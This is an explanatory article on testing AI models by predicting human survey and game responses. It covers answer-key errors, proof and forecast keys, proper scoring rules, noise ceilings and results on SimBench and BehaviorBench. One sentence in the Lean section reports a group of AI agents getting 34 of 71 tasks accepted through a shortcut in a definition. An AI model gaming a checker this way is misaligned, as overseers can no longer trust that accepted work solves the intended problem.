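# Predicting Human Responses as a Test of Strong AI Models

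## What is a test whose correct answer is a human response?

A human-response task is a test item whose correct answer is, by definition, what some person or group of people answers, chooses or does. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a collection of such items for language models, includes this example. A train will kill five people on the track unless you flip a switch to divert it to a side track, where it will kill two. The model has to predict what share of a described group would flip the switch and what share would do nothing. The researchers score the prediction by comparing its percentages with the choices that real participants made, not by judging whether flipping the switch is morally right.

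Hu and colleagues built their collection to find out whether language models could complement or replace costly studies of people. Such items also interest researchers who evaluate very capable AI, because anyone who doubts an answer can check it by asking the people concerned. This remains possible however capable the model becomes, whereas people eventually lose the ability to check the answers to most exam questions.

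### The answer-key problem

In an ordinary test of an AI model, specialists write questions and an answer key, and a person or a program marks the model's answers against the key. This works as long as the specialists know more than the model. Once the model knows more, an answer marked wrong may be the model's mistake or an error in the key, and the score doesn't show which. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) starts from this difficulty, that people's answers are a poor substitute for the truth on questions where a model surpasses them.

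Even on physics tests with ordinary answer keys, many apparent model errors come from faulty questions, keys or marking. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had faculty and graduate researchers review six widely used test sets, each in their own subfield. Of 308 apparent model errors, the reviewers traced 194 to a defective question or key, 95 to faulty marking and only 19 to the model itself. One question about the energy of a quantum system didn't specify a convention that changes the answer by a factor of four. In another case, a marking program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had the same quantity written as √6P/18. For four of the six test sets, the reviewers looked only at questions that one model had failed on every attempt, so the counts describe that model's failures rather than the tests as a whole. Physicists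 could still find the faults when they looked, although limited time and expertise meant that they covered only 56 of the 70 problems in one set.

*From Small to Large* (2026), a medical audit, used Claude Opus 5.5 to judge the answer keys of 612 exam questions. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, re-examined every complaint. The most informative questions are the 94 that all twelve tested models missed and on which at least eight of them agreed on an answer other than the key's. The audit faulted the key in 59 of these. Those judgments may well be correct, but the auditor was the same kind of system as the models being tested. If the models share a misconception, an audit like this could record it as a mistake in the key.

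Better experts would not fully remove the difficulty. According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), experts may disagree on the hardest items, and several of them have to deliberate to establish a defensible answer.

Some methods don't need a full answer key. Fluri and colleagues check whether a model's answers obey logical rules that people can understand. For instance, they found a chess engine giving opposing valuations to equivalent positions. A contradiction proves that there is an error, but consistent answers can also be wrong. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) relies on narrow experts who cannot name the right answer but can identify an option that is wrong. Suppose a question has K options and the expert rules out one, chosen uniformly at random from the K − 1 wrong ones. A model with accuracy A will then pick the ruled-out option at a rate of q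 = (1 − A)/(K − 1), which gives A = 1 − (K − 1)q. With four options, a model that picks the ruled-out one 5 percent of the time has an accuracy of 85 percent. Evaluators can calculate this without knowing any right answers, but the experts must be correct about which options are wrong.

### Three kinds of durable key

Tests based on machine-checked proofs, events in the world or human responses avoid the problem, because grading them doesn't require someone who could have answered the question.

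In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes a proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows the rules of logic. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains that people therefore need to trust only the checker, not the reasoning of the model that wrote the proof. One example is the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem that had been open for a century and a half. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had produced with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code with no explanatory paper, and Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes it as basically incomprehensible to human readers. Lean's users still certified it within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann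 Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accept the proof.

*From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) stresses that the kernel checks proofs, not statements, so a person still has to read the statement. Xena, a mathematicians' blog, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Two lines of code appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample and the statement is false. A statement that is easier than the intended one is more dangerous than a false one, because it can be proved. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* mentions a group of AI agents that got 34 of 71 Lean tasks accepted through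 a shortcut in a definition. The statement is usually far shorter than the proof, though Xena cites a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that depends on more than 10,000 lines of code.

Evaluators score a forecast, such as the probability that a bill will pass by a certain date, against what happens. FutureX and Prophet Arena, two running tests that *ForeDreamer* (2026) describes, collect open questions, record models' predictions and score them once the outcomes are known. The answers do not exist when the models make their predictions, so the models cannot look them up. However, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) points out that a question about a distant election can take years to resolve. Evaluators can shorten the wait by asking about events that happened after a model's training data ends, provided that the model has no internet access. Other outcomes,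 such as whether a program runs or who wins a game, are known within minutes. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, count these among the signals that do not need a human judgment for every answer.

Answer keys for event forecasts contain errors too. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI agents write 1,499 forecasting questions and look up the outcomes months later. They estimate that about 96 percent of the questions were verifiable and unambiguous, and that the agents recorded the outcome correctly about 95 percent of the time.

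For a human-response task, evaluators determine the correct answer by asking a sample of people and counting their responses. The people whose responses make up the key are the reference population, and the share of them giving each possible answer is the response distribution. That count remains the key even if a model knows more physics than any physicist. Much as with Lean, the weak point is that the question evaluators recorded may not match the one they meant. Of the 20 datasets that Hu and colleagues use, 8 have representative sampling, and some of the data come from US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Those workers' answers don't establish how US adults in general would answer. A survey of any kind also records only what people say they would do at a real switch, which may differ from what they would do.

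### Human answers as truth and as evidence

A human answer can be the truth that a test asks about, or it can be evidence of some other truth. Compare two items:

- What share of US adults would flip the switch?
- Is this proof valid, according to a mathematician?

In the switch item, the correct answer is whatever the adults say. If a model predicts 60 percent and a large, well-drawn survey finds 80, the model is wrong, however intelligent it is. In the proof item, the mathematician's "yes" is only evidence that the proof is valid. Its validity doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and mathematicians sometimes overlook gaps. If a much stronger model disagrees with the mathematician, the model may well be right.

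Asking more people also affects the two kinds of item differently. A large enough random sample of adults brings the key for the switch item as close to the truth as the evaluators want. Ten mathematicians will catch more slips than one, but if all ten share a mistaken belief, a hundred may share it too. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) makes a related distinction between "oracle" labels, the true ones, which nobody may be able to observe, and the human annotations that researchers use in their place. That distinction doesn't apply to the switch item, because its correct answer is defined by how people respond.

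The same record can serve in both roles. "What will this mathematician say about the proof?" is a good human-response task, and the mathematician's reply is the correct answer even if it is wrong about the proof. But a high score on this task does not prove that the model can tell valid arguments from invalid ones.

### Predicting, imitating, pleasing and being right

Answering correctly is the easiest of these to distinguish from predicting people. Hu and colleagues include factual quiz questions in their collection, but the model has to predict which answer people think is correct. If 55 percent of participants choose the right answer and 45 percent choose a popular misconception, a model that assigns all its probability to the right answer gets the quiz question right but predicts the participants' responses badly.

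Imitation is closer to prediction, but an imitator produces one human-like answer ("I would flip the switch"), while a predictor estimates how many people would give it. Evaluators can turn imitation into prediction by running the imitation many times and counting the answers. *BehaviorBench*, another collection of tests (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), similarly has a model predict the responses of many individual subjects and compares the resulting distribution with the human one. Hu and colleagues instead ask chat-style models for percentages directly. A model can do this well without sounding like a person, just as a doctor can predict a patient's symptoms without having them.

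Developers often train models to please people, meaning to produce answers they approve of, by using a reward model, a program that has learned from human judgments how to score answers. In that training, the human judgments are about model output. In a prediction test, people respond to a survey or a game, and the model's score depends on how well it predicts their responses, whether or not anyone likes the forecast. A model that flatters the respondents by predicting more generosity than they show will lose points.

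Huang and colleagues also distinguish a fourth activity, acting on one's own behalf to win. Their example is a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If everyone reasoned perfectly and expected the same of everyone else, all would pick 0. Real groups generally do not, and a player who expects an average of 36 should pick about 24. Playing well requires predicting the others, but only the chosen number is scored, so a player who predicts badly can still win by luck.

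### What the model has to predict

Huang and colleagues write human behavior as a conditional probability, p(y | x, c), leaving aside a further term for background knowledge. Here y is what someone does, x is that person's characteristics, and c is the context, such as the wording of a question or the rules of a game. Tests differ in which of these are held fixed and in what counts as a response. The items below illustrate five targets.

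| Target | Example item | What the key records |
|---|---|---|
| One person's next choice | A player picked 50, 40 and 30 in three rounds of a number game. What will the player pick next? | That player's fourth number |
| A group's response distribution | What share of US adults would flip the switch, and what share would do nothing? | The shares in a sample of US adults |
| A treatment effect | How many more people flip the switch if the side track holds one person instead of two? | The difference between two randomly assigned groups |
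| A reaction | How long will readers look at the last word of this sentence? | Measured reading times |
| A verdict reached after deliberation | Will three reviewers, after discussing this paper, accept it? | The panel's decision |

Success on one target does not guarantee success on another. Suppose that 70 percent of a group would flip the switch and that nothing known about the members tells them apart. The best guess for each person is "flip", which is right 70 percent of the time. Together, those guesses predict that everyone flips, when 30 percent would not. Huang and colleagues score individual and group predictions separately for this kind of reason.

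A treatment effect is the difference in average response between people shown one version of a stimulus and people shown another. A model can misjudge both averages by the same amount in the same direction and still predict the difference correctly. Random assignment matters when the measured difference is used as the correct answer, because otherwise the two groups might have differed from the start.

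The stimulus can also be an AI system's own action, such as a hint from a tutoring program. *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (2026) searched 113 works for tests in which researchers assign the system's action, record a real person's response and score a forecast that depends on that action. Nine studies assigned an action and measured human responses, all of them in robotics or tutoring and none with language models. Only two of the nine directly scored a forecast that depended on the action.

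Reading times differ from the other targets because people can hardly report them, so researchers have to measure them. A deliberated verdict depends on which arguments the panel discussed, and a second panel might decide otherwise. It is also the target for which it is easiest to confuse the correct answer to one question with evidence about another. For example, peer reviewers' decision on a paper is the correct answer to what they decided, but it is only evidence of whether the paper is good, which is what most people who ask about the decision want to know.

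### Why oversight researchers want checkable keys

Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising systems whose work people cannot fully check. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the aim as supervision that stays reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance. In one proposed method, two copies of a model argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.

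We can find out whether such a method works only if somebody knows when the judge got it right. Bowman and colleagues propose experiments in which non-experts supervise a model and the final result is graded by experts or against an existing answer key. They want methods that eventually succeed on the first attempt, without this grading. But a method that has passed only where experts could grade it may fail where they cannot, and *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) warns that evaluators will not be able to rely on human verification forever.

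A durable answer key would let the grading continue past that point. Researchers could give human judges a proof that Lean has already accepted or rejected, withhold Lean's result, and count how often the judges, with a model's help, reach the right conclusion. They could also have judges assess a model's forecasts of survey results before the surveys go out, then check which of the bad forecasts the judges caught.

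## How are such predictions scored, and what is the best possible score?

Forecasts of how people will respond are rarely exactly right, so evaluators measure how far they are from the actual result. The appropriate measure depends on whether that result is one person's choice, a set of percentages or a one-time event. Even a perfect forecaster would have some error, because people differ and surveys reach only some of them. A raw score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the best score anyone could have expected.

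### Measures of error

Evaluators usually score predictions of one person's choice among a few options by accuracy, the share of choices that the model predicts correctly. Accuracy is too crude for numerical answers because it ignores how far off a prediction is. If a player picks 50, predictions of 49 and 5 both count as wrong. For such answers, Huang and colleagues therefore use mean absolute error, the average gap between the predicted and actual numbers.

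Scoring a forecast of a response distribution requires a measure that compares whole sets of percentages. One such measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the forecast and actual shares. If 60 percent of a group choose option A, 30 percent B and 10 percent C, and a model forecasts 50, 30 and 20 percent, the distance is half of 0.10 + 0 + 0.10, or 0.10. Identical distributions have a distance of 0, and distributions with no overlap have a distance of 1. The distance is also the smallest share of people who would have to switch options to turn the forecast into the actual distribution.

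Wasserstein distance also takes into account how far the misplaced people would have to move. Suppose A, B and C are "agree", "neutral" and "disagree", and the true split is 60/30/10. Forecasts of 50/40/10 and 50/30/20 both misplace a tenth of the group, so they have the same total variation distance. But the first puts those people one step from their true answer, for a Wasserstein distance of 0.10, while the second puts them two steps away, for 0.20. Wasserstein distance makes sense only if the options have an order. It also depends on the scale. Some of the games that Huang and colleagues use allow choices from 0 to 100 and others only from 0 to 20, so they convert all choices to a 0–100 scale before averaging.

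Evaluators can use the Brier score or the log score when an outcome, such as a review panel's verdict, happens only once and so gives no distribution to compare with the forecast. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines the Brier score for a yes-or-no event as (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The log score is −log of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both. If a forecaster gives a paper a 70 percent chance of acceptance and the panel accepts it, the Brier score is 0.09 and the log score is 0.36 (with natural logarithms). If the panel rejects it, the scores are 0.49 and 1.20.

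The Brier and log scores differ most for forecasts near 0 or 1. A forecaster who is 99 percent sure and wrong gets a Brier score of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, and a log score of 4.6. The log score has no maximum, and a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) works out the consequences for rare events. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, a forecast of 0 has a better expected Brier score than any forecast above 2 in 1,000. The Brier score is therefore a poor choice if evaluators care whether a model gives a rare response any probability at all.

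| Target | Suitable measures |
|---|---|
| One person's choice among options | Accuracy; Brier or log score if the model gives probabilities |
| One person's number, such as a reading time | Mean absolute error |
| Response distribution over unordered options | Total variation distance |
| Response distribution on an ordered scale | Wasserstein distance |
| Treatment effect | Absolute or squared error of the predicted difference |
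| A panel's verdict or another one-time event | Brier or log score |

If a model predicts a probability distribution for a single number, such as how long one reader will look at a word, evaluators can use the continuous ranked probability score. This score applies the Brier score to the question "will the number be at most x?" and adds up the results over every possible x.

These measures have different units, so evaluators cannot average them directly. Huang and colleagues rank models by mean win rate, the share of other models that a model beats on a task, averaged over tasks. This is convenient for ranking, but a model can beat all the others and still predict people badly, and adding a new model can change the other models' win rates.

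### Why a scoring rule has to be proper

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe, and strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, Brier proposed his score in 1950 because he wanted a rule that dishonest forecasters could not exploit. McCarthy gave the first clear statement of the general idea in 1956.

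An improper scoring rule can reward a model for exaggerating. Suppose that a model has good reason to put the chance of acceptance at 70 percent, and that evaluators score it by the absolute error, |y − p|. If the model reports 0.7, its expected error is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If it reports 1, its expected error is only 0.30, so it does better by exaggerating. Under the Brier score, the honest report does better, with an expected score of 0.21 against 0.30 for the exaggerated one. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) gives the absolute error as an example of an improper rule. The closely related linear score equals the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, reports that it is still in common use. Developers can train a model directly on a score, so an improper one could lead the model to overstate its confidence.

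Accuracy is a proper scoring rule, but not a strictly proper one. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that accuracy depends only on which side of one half a probability falls. Predictions of 51 percent and 99 percent therefore get the same credit.

The choice between proper rules still matters. Waghmare and Ziegel note that two proper rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Only a perfect forecaster is sure to rank first under both.

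Total variation distance has the same fault as the linear score if the key comes from a single respondent. The key then puts 100 percent on that person's answer, and the distance is one minus the probability the model gave that answer. With more respondents, the fault nearly disappears. If 65 percent of a population would say yes and evaluators ask only 10 people, a forecast of 70 percent has a lower expected distance than the true 65 percent, but only by about 0.001.

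Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl (2013), in *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models*, found a similar problem with Wasserstein distance. In their example, the true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. When forecasts are scored against a single observation, the true distribution has an expected distance of 1/3, but a forecast that puts all its probability on 1/2 gets a better score of 1/4. In simulations, forecasts that were too concentrated still had some advantage with up to 25 observations. Each survey task in BehaviorBench has 1,000 responses to a 50-question personality survey, or about 20 per question, so the problem could arise there, although the advantage is probably small on a five-point answer scale. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues recommend measures derived from proper scoring rules, which do not have this problem at any sample size. For unordered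 options, one such measure is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and observed percentages.

### The SimBench score

Hu and colleagues convert total variation distance into a score on which higher is better:

S = 100 (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U))

P is the human response distribution, Q is the model's forecast and U is the uniform distribution, which gives every option the same share. A perfect forecast scores 100 and a uniform one scores 0.

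For the group that splits 60/30/10, the uniform forecast gives each option 33.3 percent, and its distance from the human answers is half of 0.267 + 0.033 + 0.233, or 0.267. The forecast of 50/30/20 has a distance of 0.10, so its score is 100 × (1 − 0.10/0.267) = 62.5. A model that puts all its probability on A correctly identifies the favorite, but its distance is half of 0.40 + 0.30 + 0.10, or 0.40, so it scores −50, which is worse than the uniform forecast's score of 0.

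The formula is undefined when people split evenly, because P then equals U and the denominator is zero. When the split is nearly even, a small error can produce a very low score. If people divide 51/49 and a model forecasts 55/45, the model is off by 4 points and the uniform forecast by 1, so the score is −300. Hu and colleagues avoid both problems by replacing the denominator with its average over all the questions in the same dataset. If that average is 0.20, the 55/45 forecast scores 80.

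With this change, an error of a given size lowers the score by the same amount on every question within a dataset, but that amount differs between datasets. It is larger where people tend to split evenly, because the average denominator is small. A uniform forecast still scores 0 on average over a dataset, though it may score above or below 0 on a particular question.

Ratios of this kind can make a score improper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) discusses skill scores, which measure a forecaster's improvement over a baseline as a fraction of the largest possible improvement. Skill scores are generally improper even if the underlying score is proper, because the denominator depends on the outcome. An uncertain forecaster can gain by overstating the probability of outcomes with a small denominator, where errors lower the score more.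 For the Brier score, this gain becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows. Averaging the denominator probably has a similar effect in SimBench, where most datasets contribute hundreds of questions, though the smallest contributes only 15.

### The noise ceiling

The noise ceiling is the highest expected score any predictor could achieve, given sampling error and variation among people. It is lower than a perfect score on almost every human-response task.

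As in the switch example, variation among people limits predictions about individuals. If nothing known about the members of the 60/30/10 group distinguishes them, no predictor can average better than 60 percent accuracy, which it would get by always choosing A. A model that answered at random in the right proportions would reproduce the group's distribution but match individuals only 46 percent of the time (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01). Relevant facts about individuals can raise this limit. For example, if nearly all the older members choose A, a predictor given each person's age can do better than 60 percent.

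A forecast of the group's percentages avoids this limit, but sampling error still affects its score. Suppose a population is split 50/50 and a model forecasts exactly that. A survey of 100 people will usually find a slightly different split, such as 47/53, and the expected total variation distance between forecast and survey is about 0.04. With 1,000 people, it is about 0.013. For a two-option question on which a share p of the population would say yes, the expected distance with n respondents is approximately √(2p(1 − p)/(πn)), so evaluators need four times as many respondents to halve the distance.

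This can substantially lower a SimBench score. The minimum group size is 300 respondents in 11 of its 20 datasets, 100 in five others and 10 in two. If we keep the denominator at 0.267, a perfect forecast of the 60/30/10 split would score about 89 on average against a sample of 300, 81 against a sample of 100 and 43 against a sample of 10. Hu and colleagues avoided testing predictions for combined groups, such as women aged 30 to 49, because the smaller samples would have made the answer key too noisy.

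Treatment effects are noisier still, because the measured difference contains the sampling error of both groups. With 100 people in each group and about half of them saying yes, the measured difference will miss the true one by an average of 5.6 percentage points. If the true effect is 5 points, even a forecast of exactly 5 will miss the measured effect by more than 5 points on average.

Huang and colleagues estimate the sampling part of the ceiling from the human answers themselves. Because lower Wasserstein distances are better, their estimate is a floor:

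1. They take the human answers for a task and draw a new sample of the same size from them at random, with replacement, so that some answers appear more than once and others not at all.
2. They compute the Wasserstein distance between the original answers and the new sample, averaging over the games, survey questions or personality traits in the task.
3. They repeat this 1,000 times and take the mean.

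The method, known as bootstrapping, works because the new sample differs from the original by about as much as the original differs from the population. The floor is 2.0 points on the 0–100 scale for first-round choices in games, and about 0.26 points for answers on the five-point survey scale. On average over the tasks, the lowest distance any model reached was 4.6 times the floor, so sampling error explains only a small part of the models' errors.

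Even a perfect simulator would usually score above this floor, because Huang and colleagues build the model's distribution from individual simulated answers, which adds sampling error. If a perfect simulator produced as many independent answers as there were people in the human sample, its expected distance would be about 1.4 times the floor.

### Completeness

Scores from different tests are hard to compare because some behavior is more predictable than other behavior. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) note in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* that 55 percent accuracy would be strikingly good for predicting from past returns whether a stock will rise or fall, but very poor for predicting the Earth's motion from the positions of the Sun and planets.

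Their measure, completeness, is the share of the predictable variation that a model captures:

completeness = (error of a naive rule − error of the model) / (error of a naive rule − lowest achievable error)

Suppose the naive rule is to guess at random, which is wrong 66.7 percent of the time on three-option questions. If the best possible predictor is wrong 40 percent of the time, a model that is wrong 45 percent of the time has a completeness of (66.7 − 45)/(66.7 − 40), or 81 percent. Its accuracy is only 55 percent, but most of its errors are unavoidable.

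The lowest achievable error is difficult to find. Fudenberg and colleagues estimate it with a method they call table lookup. For each combination of known features, the method finds the training cases with exactly that combination and uses the prediction that fits them best. The researchers then measure its error on held-out data. For a survey question about a single group, this amounts to using some respondents to predict the rest. Table lookup needs many observations of each combination, so it fails if there are too many features or if they vary continuously.

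The researchers applied the measure to established theories of human behavior. Cumulative prospect theory, a leading account of how people value gambles, had a mean squared error of 67.38, which is hard to interpret on its own. The theory was 95 percent complete, so its predictions could improve little without new information about the people or the gambles. For how people produce supposedly random sequences, the best model they tested was only 24 percent complete, so it missed much of the behavior that could be predicted from the available features.

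Except that it averages the denominator, SimBench's formula is the same as completeness. The error is total variation distance, the naive rule is a uniform forecast, and the lowest achievable error is assumed to be zero. Sampling error makes zero unattainable, so SimBench scores understate how much of the predictable variation a model captures, most of all for the datasets with the fewest respondents.

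Completeness depends on which features and test items researchers choose. If they add a useful feature, such as each respondent's income, the lowest achievable error falls, and so does the completeness of any model that ignores income. Fudenberg and colleagues also found that the same theory could be more or less complete depending on which experiments they used.

A theory with adjustable parameters can also reach a high completeness because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes a companion measure, restrictiveness, which tests how well a theory can fit artificial data. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes a version of completeness based on all the predictions a theory allows, weighted by their probability, instead of only the best-fitting ones. Flexibility matters less for a language model that evaluators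 use as is, with a fixed prompt, because they don't fit it to the test data.

### Equivalent sample size

Another way to interpret a score is to convert it into an amount of human data. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (Gao, Han and Liang, 2026) defines a language model's equivalent sample size as the smallest number of real observations a conventional algorithm needs to predict at least as well as the language model does without any. An equivalent sample size of 500 means a researcher would need data on about 500 people to match the model.

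To estimate it, they first measure the language model's error on the full dataset. They then divide the data into blocks of, say, 50 people, train the algorithm on one block, test it on everyone else, and repeat this for every block. The average of these test errors gives the algorithm's expected error with 50 training examples. They do the same for other block sizes and find the size at which the algorithm's error falls to the language model's.

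They tested OpenAI's ChatGPT-4 on the 2021 wave of the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of US households. For each respondent, they gave the model a description including age, occupation, education, state and religion, and asked whether such a person would own a home, drink or smoke, or how much they would earn per hour. The model's training data ended in April 2023 and the survey data came out in October 2024, so the answers are unlikely to have been in the training data. They compared the model with a penalized regression, which drops features that contribute little, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees.

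| Outcome | Language model's error | Equivalent sample size, against regression | Equivalent sample size, against random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeownership | 24% wrong | at least 676 | at least 590 |
| Drinking | 40% wrong | at least 59 | at least 41 |
| Hourly wage | 12.50 (root mean squared error) | at least 20 | at least 17 |
| Smoking | 23% wrong | at least 1 | at least 1 |

The figures are lower bounds at 95 percent confidence. Homeownership and smoking show why raw error is a poor measure of the model's knowledge. The model was wrong about equally often on both, but an algorithm would need at least 590 observations to match it on homeownership. For smoking, Gao and colleagues could not rule out that an algorithm trained on a single person would do as well. This is probably because most respondents don't smoke, so an algorithm trained on one nonsmoker will predict "no" for everybody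 and usually be right.

These estimates are for an older model, and stronger ones may do better. They also depend on the prompt and on the comparison algorithm. A weak algorithm needs more data to match the language model, which raises the equivalent sample size and makes the language model look better. An algorithm that is too rigid may never match it with any amount of data, and the equivalent sample size is then infinite. Gao and colleagues recommend comparing language models with algorithms that suit the problem.

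Gao and colleagues also extend the measure to treatment effects, although nobody can observe the same person both with and without the treatment. They replace each person's outcome with a transformed one whose average equals the effect. If half of the participants receive the treatment at random, this means multiplying treated people's outcomes by 2 and everyone else's by −2. Evaluators can then score both the language model and the algorithm on how well they predict the transformed outcomes.

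A forecast of a response distribution can be scored more simply by how many people a survey would need to be equally accurate. This resembles an older measure that Gao and colleagues cite, the equivalent number of observations, which is the number of people whose average response would predict as well as the theory does. Suppose a population is split 50/50 and a model forecasts 60/40. By the formula for sampling error, a survey of 16 people chosen at random would also miss by about 10 points on average, so the forecast is about as accurate as that survey. A forecast of 54/46 would be about as accurate as a survey of 100 people.

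## How well do models predict people, and do stronger models do it better?

Language models predict human responses much better than chance, but their errors are usually several times larger than sampling noise would explain. Larger and more knowledgeable models tend to do better, most clearly on opinion surveys. Making models larger has helped little with some behavior, such as choices between gambles. The most powerful models are also worse than weaker ones at accounting for how long people spend reading each word.

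### Predicting groups

SimBench, Hu and colleagues' collection of 20 datasets, has one part with 7,167 questions about broad groups, such as all the Mechanical Turk workers in a dataset, and another with 6,343 questions about narrower groups, such as people aged 30 to 49. The respondents come from more than 130 countries. Hu and colleagues tested 45 models with up to 405 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

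Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.80 out of 100, which means it closed about 40 percent of the gap between a uniform forecast and a perfect one. On average, its forecasts assigned 19 percent of respondents to the wrong option, compared with 35 percent for the uniform forecast. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 followed with about 34.5 each. Of the 45 models, 34 scored below 20, and ten of those scored below 0. All the models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so current ones can probably do better.

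The models did best on stated opinions, with top scores around 60 on a dataset of US opinion polls. They did worse on choices, such as which of two gambles to take or whom a self-driving car should spare. Even the best models often did worse than the uniform forecast on three datasets: a questionnaire about manipulating others, a survey of conspiracy beliefs and a set of joke ratings. Hu and colleagues suspect that developers' efforts to make models well-behaved keep the models from representing people with objectionable views. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 scored 61.9 on a questionnaire about right-wing authoritarianism.

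Five leading models scored between 1.3 and 4.6 points lower when asked about a specific group instead of the general population. The drop was largest for groups defined by how religious people are, at 9.9 points, and was only 1.2 points for groups defined by gender. The researchers picked questions on which groups differ most, so the typical drop is probably smaller.

### Predicting individuals

Huang and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on BehaviorBench. In three of its tasks, a model predicts how a particular person answered an item in a personality questionnaire. Each item has five options, so a random guess is right 20 percent of the time.

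| What the model knows about the person | Best accuracy | Accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a small model |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 32.4% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 24.3% |
| Answers to the preceding items | 43.1% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 37.0% |
| Answers to all 49 other items | 49.0% (Claude Opus 5) | 37.2% |

Even when given 49 of a person's answers, the best model was wrong about half the time. Some of those errors were unavoidable, since people who take the same questionnaire twice don't always give the same answers. Researchers would have to question the same people again to find out how many of the errors were unavoidable.

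Predicting moves in economic games was harder. The lowest average error was 17.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100 when models had a player's earlier rounds and predicted the next one, and 24.8 when they had only the player's moves in other games.

Huang and colleagues found that the lowest distances for group distributions averaged 4.6 times the sampling floor, but the ratio varied widely by task. The best model came within 1.3 times the floor when predicting questionnaire answers from a person's other answers, which left little room to improve. The best distance was about eight times the floor for first-round moves in games and about nine times for moves predicted from other games.

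Small models look better on another collection, the SOUL-Index, which *OdysSim* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compiled from 23 tasks that involve simulating people. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each averaged about 65 out of 100, and OSim, a model with only 8 billion parameters, averaged 64.6. The researchers had trained OSim on 21.4 million human interactions and then on each type of task in the test. They did not train it for BehaviorBench, where it scored only 37.8 percent on the third questionnaire task, about the same as Qwen3-4B.

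The SOUL-Index average is also hard to interpret as a measure of predicting people, because only some of its 23 tasks involve predicting human responses. In several tasks, another AI model scores how human-like an answer is. Others test whether a model can work out what a character in a story believes, and the correct answer doesn't depend on what people say.

Simple methods can compete with language models when there is useful text to learn from. *Can you out-predict the AI?*, a project page, summarizes a study in which 1,511 Serbian participants each reacted to 56 social media posts and 27 models predicted their reactions. A conventional classifier that weighs the words in the post and the participant's profile predicted "likes" slightly better than the best language model, GPT-5.2. The models predicted reactions to positive posts more accurately (67.9 percent) than reactions to negative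 ones (54.8 percent).

### Why individual and group rankings differ

A model can be good at predicting individuals and much worse at reproducing the group. The table gives the ranks of five of the 20 models in BehaviorBench and the standard deviation of each model's predictions as a fraction of the human standard deviation.

| Model | Rank on individuals | Rank on groups | Spread relative to people |
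|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 3 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 9 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 | 11 | 0.63 |
| Centaur | 18 | 2 | 0.93 |

This figure is between 0.53 and 0.70 for every general-purpose model for which Huang and colleagues report it, so the people these models simulate are less varied than real people. Centaur, a Llama model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, comes much closer to human variety but is poor at predicting which person will do what.

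Much of this conflict would arise even for an ideal predictor. Suppose that people's scores have a standard deviation of 20, and that known facts about them explain half of the variance. The best single prediction for each person is the average score of people like them. These predictions have a standard deviation of only 14.1, or 0.71 of the human figure, and a typical (root mean squared) error of 14.1. A model could instead pick at random one of the scores that similar people give. Its predictions would then have the full standard deviation of 20, but its typical error would also rise to 20.

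The relative spread of the best predictions is the square root of the share of variance that the known facts explain. An ideal predictor would produce a value of 0.53 if those facts explained 28 percent of the variance, so a narrow spread does not prove that a model misunderstands people. Evaluators can avoid having to choose between the best guess and a realistic amount of variety by asking for a probability for every option for each person. Averaging those probabilities across people gives a forecast for the group.

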